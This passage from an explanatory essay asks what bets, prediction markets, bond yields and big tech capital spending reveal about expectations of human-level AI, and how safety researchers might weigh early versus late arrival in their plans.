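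They would also have to agree on what counts as human-level AI. A bet on a narrower question avoids some of these problems. One forum commenter says he made an 8:1 bet with Daniel Kokotajlo on whether the scenario *AI 2027* would prove as accurate as Kokotajlo's previous forecast. Someone will still have to judge the scenario's accuracy, but they can do so without waiting for AGI.

The amounts people bet on their forecasts are usually too small to outweigh other motives. A founder who loses $10,000 on a public bet may have gained far more from the attention. And in the laboratory, experiments that paid people for accuracy found almost as much wishful thinking as those that didn't.

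Prediction markets let many people bet at once, but they have the same trouble with distant questions. Sarma and colleagues point out that traders' money is tied up until the question resolves and that few people trade on such questions, so someone with a large stake in AI companies could move the price to influence public opinion. They also think these markets' dates are too early because the markets need a clear test of AGI, and a test that a judge can apply is usually easier to pass than the broader goal.

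### Do interest rates reveal what investors believe?

Bond investors risk far more money than people who bet with each other online, and few of them care about winning an argument over AGI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that these investors' expectations should show up in long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation).

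People who expect to be either much richer or dead in 20 years have less reason to save today. They lend less and want to borrow more, so interest rates rise. This makes real interest rates an attractive measure of expectations about AI, because both hope and fear about AI should raise them. Share prices are harder to interpret because AI could raise companies' profits, but higher interest rates would make those future profits worth less today, and extinction would make them worth nothing.

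In the simplest textbook model,

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth

where impatience includes the yearly risk of death and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, which is how Chow and colleagues define the effect of transformative AI that goes well, gives 31%.

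Interest rates would rise less if investors were unsure about AI. Suppose they see a 50% chance that within 30 years people will be either extinct or so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters. A bond that pays out in 30 years is then worth about half as much to them, which raises its yearly return by about 2.3 percentage points. If they saw a 50% chance of this within ten years, the yearly return on a ten-year bond would rise by about 7 points.

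Chow and colleagues found that higher real interest rates were followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. They measured real rates using bonds whose payments rise with inflation, a cleaner measure than most earlier studies had. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation and that the data points overlap, but they found similar results using surveys of expected inflation in 89 countries.

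In the blog post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) went further and called a one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years. A one-year rate is poor evidence about the next 20 years, because in the simple model it depends on growth over the next year. The 30-year rate was more relevant, and at 1.6% it was also low.

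Interest rates have since risen. Robertson (2026) reports in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that by August real borrowing costs in major economies were at their highest in more than a decade. According to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), the ten-year US government bond yielded 5.34% in early October, before subtracting inflation, and the 30-year bond reached 5.69%. Analysts at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, and a larger share to inflation and government deficits.

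Companies have been borrowing heavily to build data centres, which raises interest rates even if the lenders dismiss AGI. Higher rates therefore don't show that bond investors now expect AGI. The Straits Times' *Bond market's big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* reports that large, creditworthy companies, led by technology firms, had sold about $1.7 trillion of bonds in 2026, up 29% on the year before. When AI shares fell sharply in one week, ten-year yields fell by about 0.17 percentage points. Changed growth expectations could explain that fall, but borrowing and nervous investors could explain it just as well.

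*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) offers a closer test by measuring how US bond yields moved around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The simplest version of the theory predicts the opposite, that impressive new models should raise long-term yields. The fall was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier.

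Bond investors seem to react to AI progress, but in the opposite direction from the one Chow and colleagues predict. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) calls this a puzzle. In the simplest model, each release led investors to lower either their forecast of annual consumption growth, by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited wealth, by about 0.1 points. Either would be an odd response to good news about AI.

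Andrews and Farboodi describe several other explanations for falling yields. AI may move wealth to people who save a large share of it, or make workers save more because they fear for their wages. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also argues that falling yields needn't mean lower expected growth. Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make it easier for the US government to pay its debts, so investors might accept a lower return on its bonds.

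Theory does little to settle how transformative AI would affect interest rates, as two models by the economist Caleb Maresca show. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people's share of AI labour after transformative AI arrives depends on their wealth, so they compete to build up wealth beforehand. Blockworks, a financial news company, reports that interest rates reach 16% in that model. In his second model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but interest rates fall to almost zero because people who live on wages and can't buy risky assets rush to save. Maresca says the two models mark the ends of the range of possibilities.

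Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a related objection, that "economic growth" can take different forms. For example, people who expect AI to produce an expensive cure for ageing might save more to afford it.

Because the range is so wide, low real rates in 2023 were weak evidence against human-level AI arriving early, and high rates in 2026 are weak evidence for it. Interest rates would be more useful evidence if economists agreed in advance which movements would count for an early date and which would count against it.

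### Does investment reveal what companies believe?

A company that privately expected AGI in 2050 would be taking a large risk if it spent as though AGI were due in 2029. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate that capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025 and will reach about $755 billion in 2026. They say these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match.

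Wachter and Wachter then found that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7-fold to justify the spending expected by 2027. That rise alone would add about five percentage points in total to US economic growth by 2030, which is large by ordinary standards but far below the 30% a year that transformative AI might bring. The companies could therefore be investing rationally without expecting human-level AI soon.

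Their most dramatic scenario adds 58 percentage points by 2030. But it assumes further jumps in productivity, based partly on the industry's own forecasts, so the result isn't independent support for those forecasts. Their model also gives another reason to be cautious about interpreting interest rates. Expected long-term growth in the model is about 7% a year, yet the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because the future is so uncertain that people still want safe assets.

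Sarma and colleagues call the companies' spending an implicit forecast and note that no earlier AI boom approached this scale. But they also see a circularity, since many of the biggest spenders make the boldest forecasts. A company might also spend heavily even if it thinks AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because it would be ruined if a rival built AGI first. If it saw a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, and having enough data centres at that moment would be worth $2 trillion, spending up to $200 billion would make sense.

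A company's investment in AI is better evidence that its leaders are sincere than that their timelines are right. It makes faked enthusiasm less likely, but does nothing to rule out motivated reasoning, because people can sincerely talk themselves into a bad investment, particularly with other people's money.

### Probability and planning

A safety researcher can prepare mostly for early AI without expecting it. Suppose she thinks human-level AI has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and that an hour of her work is worth five times as much if it arrives by then. The early case gets a weight of 0.2 × 5 = 1 in her plans and the late case gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so she should give the early case about 56% of her attention.

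A critic who thinks she is biased should ask about the 20% and the five separately, because correcting the probability for motive doesn't change how valuable her work would be if AI came early. 80,000 Hours uses the example of an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode. Nobody should board it, even if they don't expect it to explode.

The early case doesn't always deserve the extra weight. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Each person's help may count for more if automation comes by 2027, but a later date gives people more time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem.

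Forethought estimates that preventing an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, partly because a slower transition would carry less risk of a few people seizing power. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore have to cut it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately may be able to do this, but that donors probably can't, because it takes time to spend large sums well. For work on improving the future after people have avoided a takeover, it favours cases more than ten years away.

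Estimates of how much the next few years matter are even harder to check than forecast dates, so motives can influence them as well. A researcher whose skills will be useful only in the next few years has a reason to think those years matter most, while someone planning a ten-year research programme has a reason to think the opposite. Forecasters can at least separate the two judgements by publishing their probability for each date first, then explaining any extra weight they give to the next few years.

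A plan should also cover more than the most likely date. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo gave AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next and 37% later. He is one of the best-known believers in short timelines, but even someone who accepted his forecast would have had reason to prepare for all three possibilities. A project that takes five years to produce results, such as writing a book or training new researchers, keeps 80% of its expected value if there is a 20% chance that AI arrives first and makes it useless.
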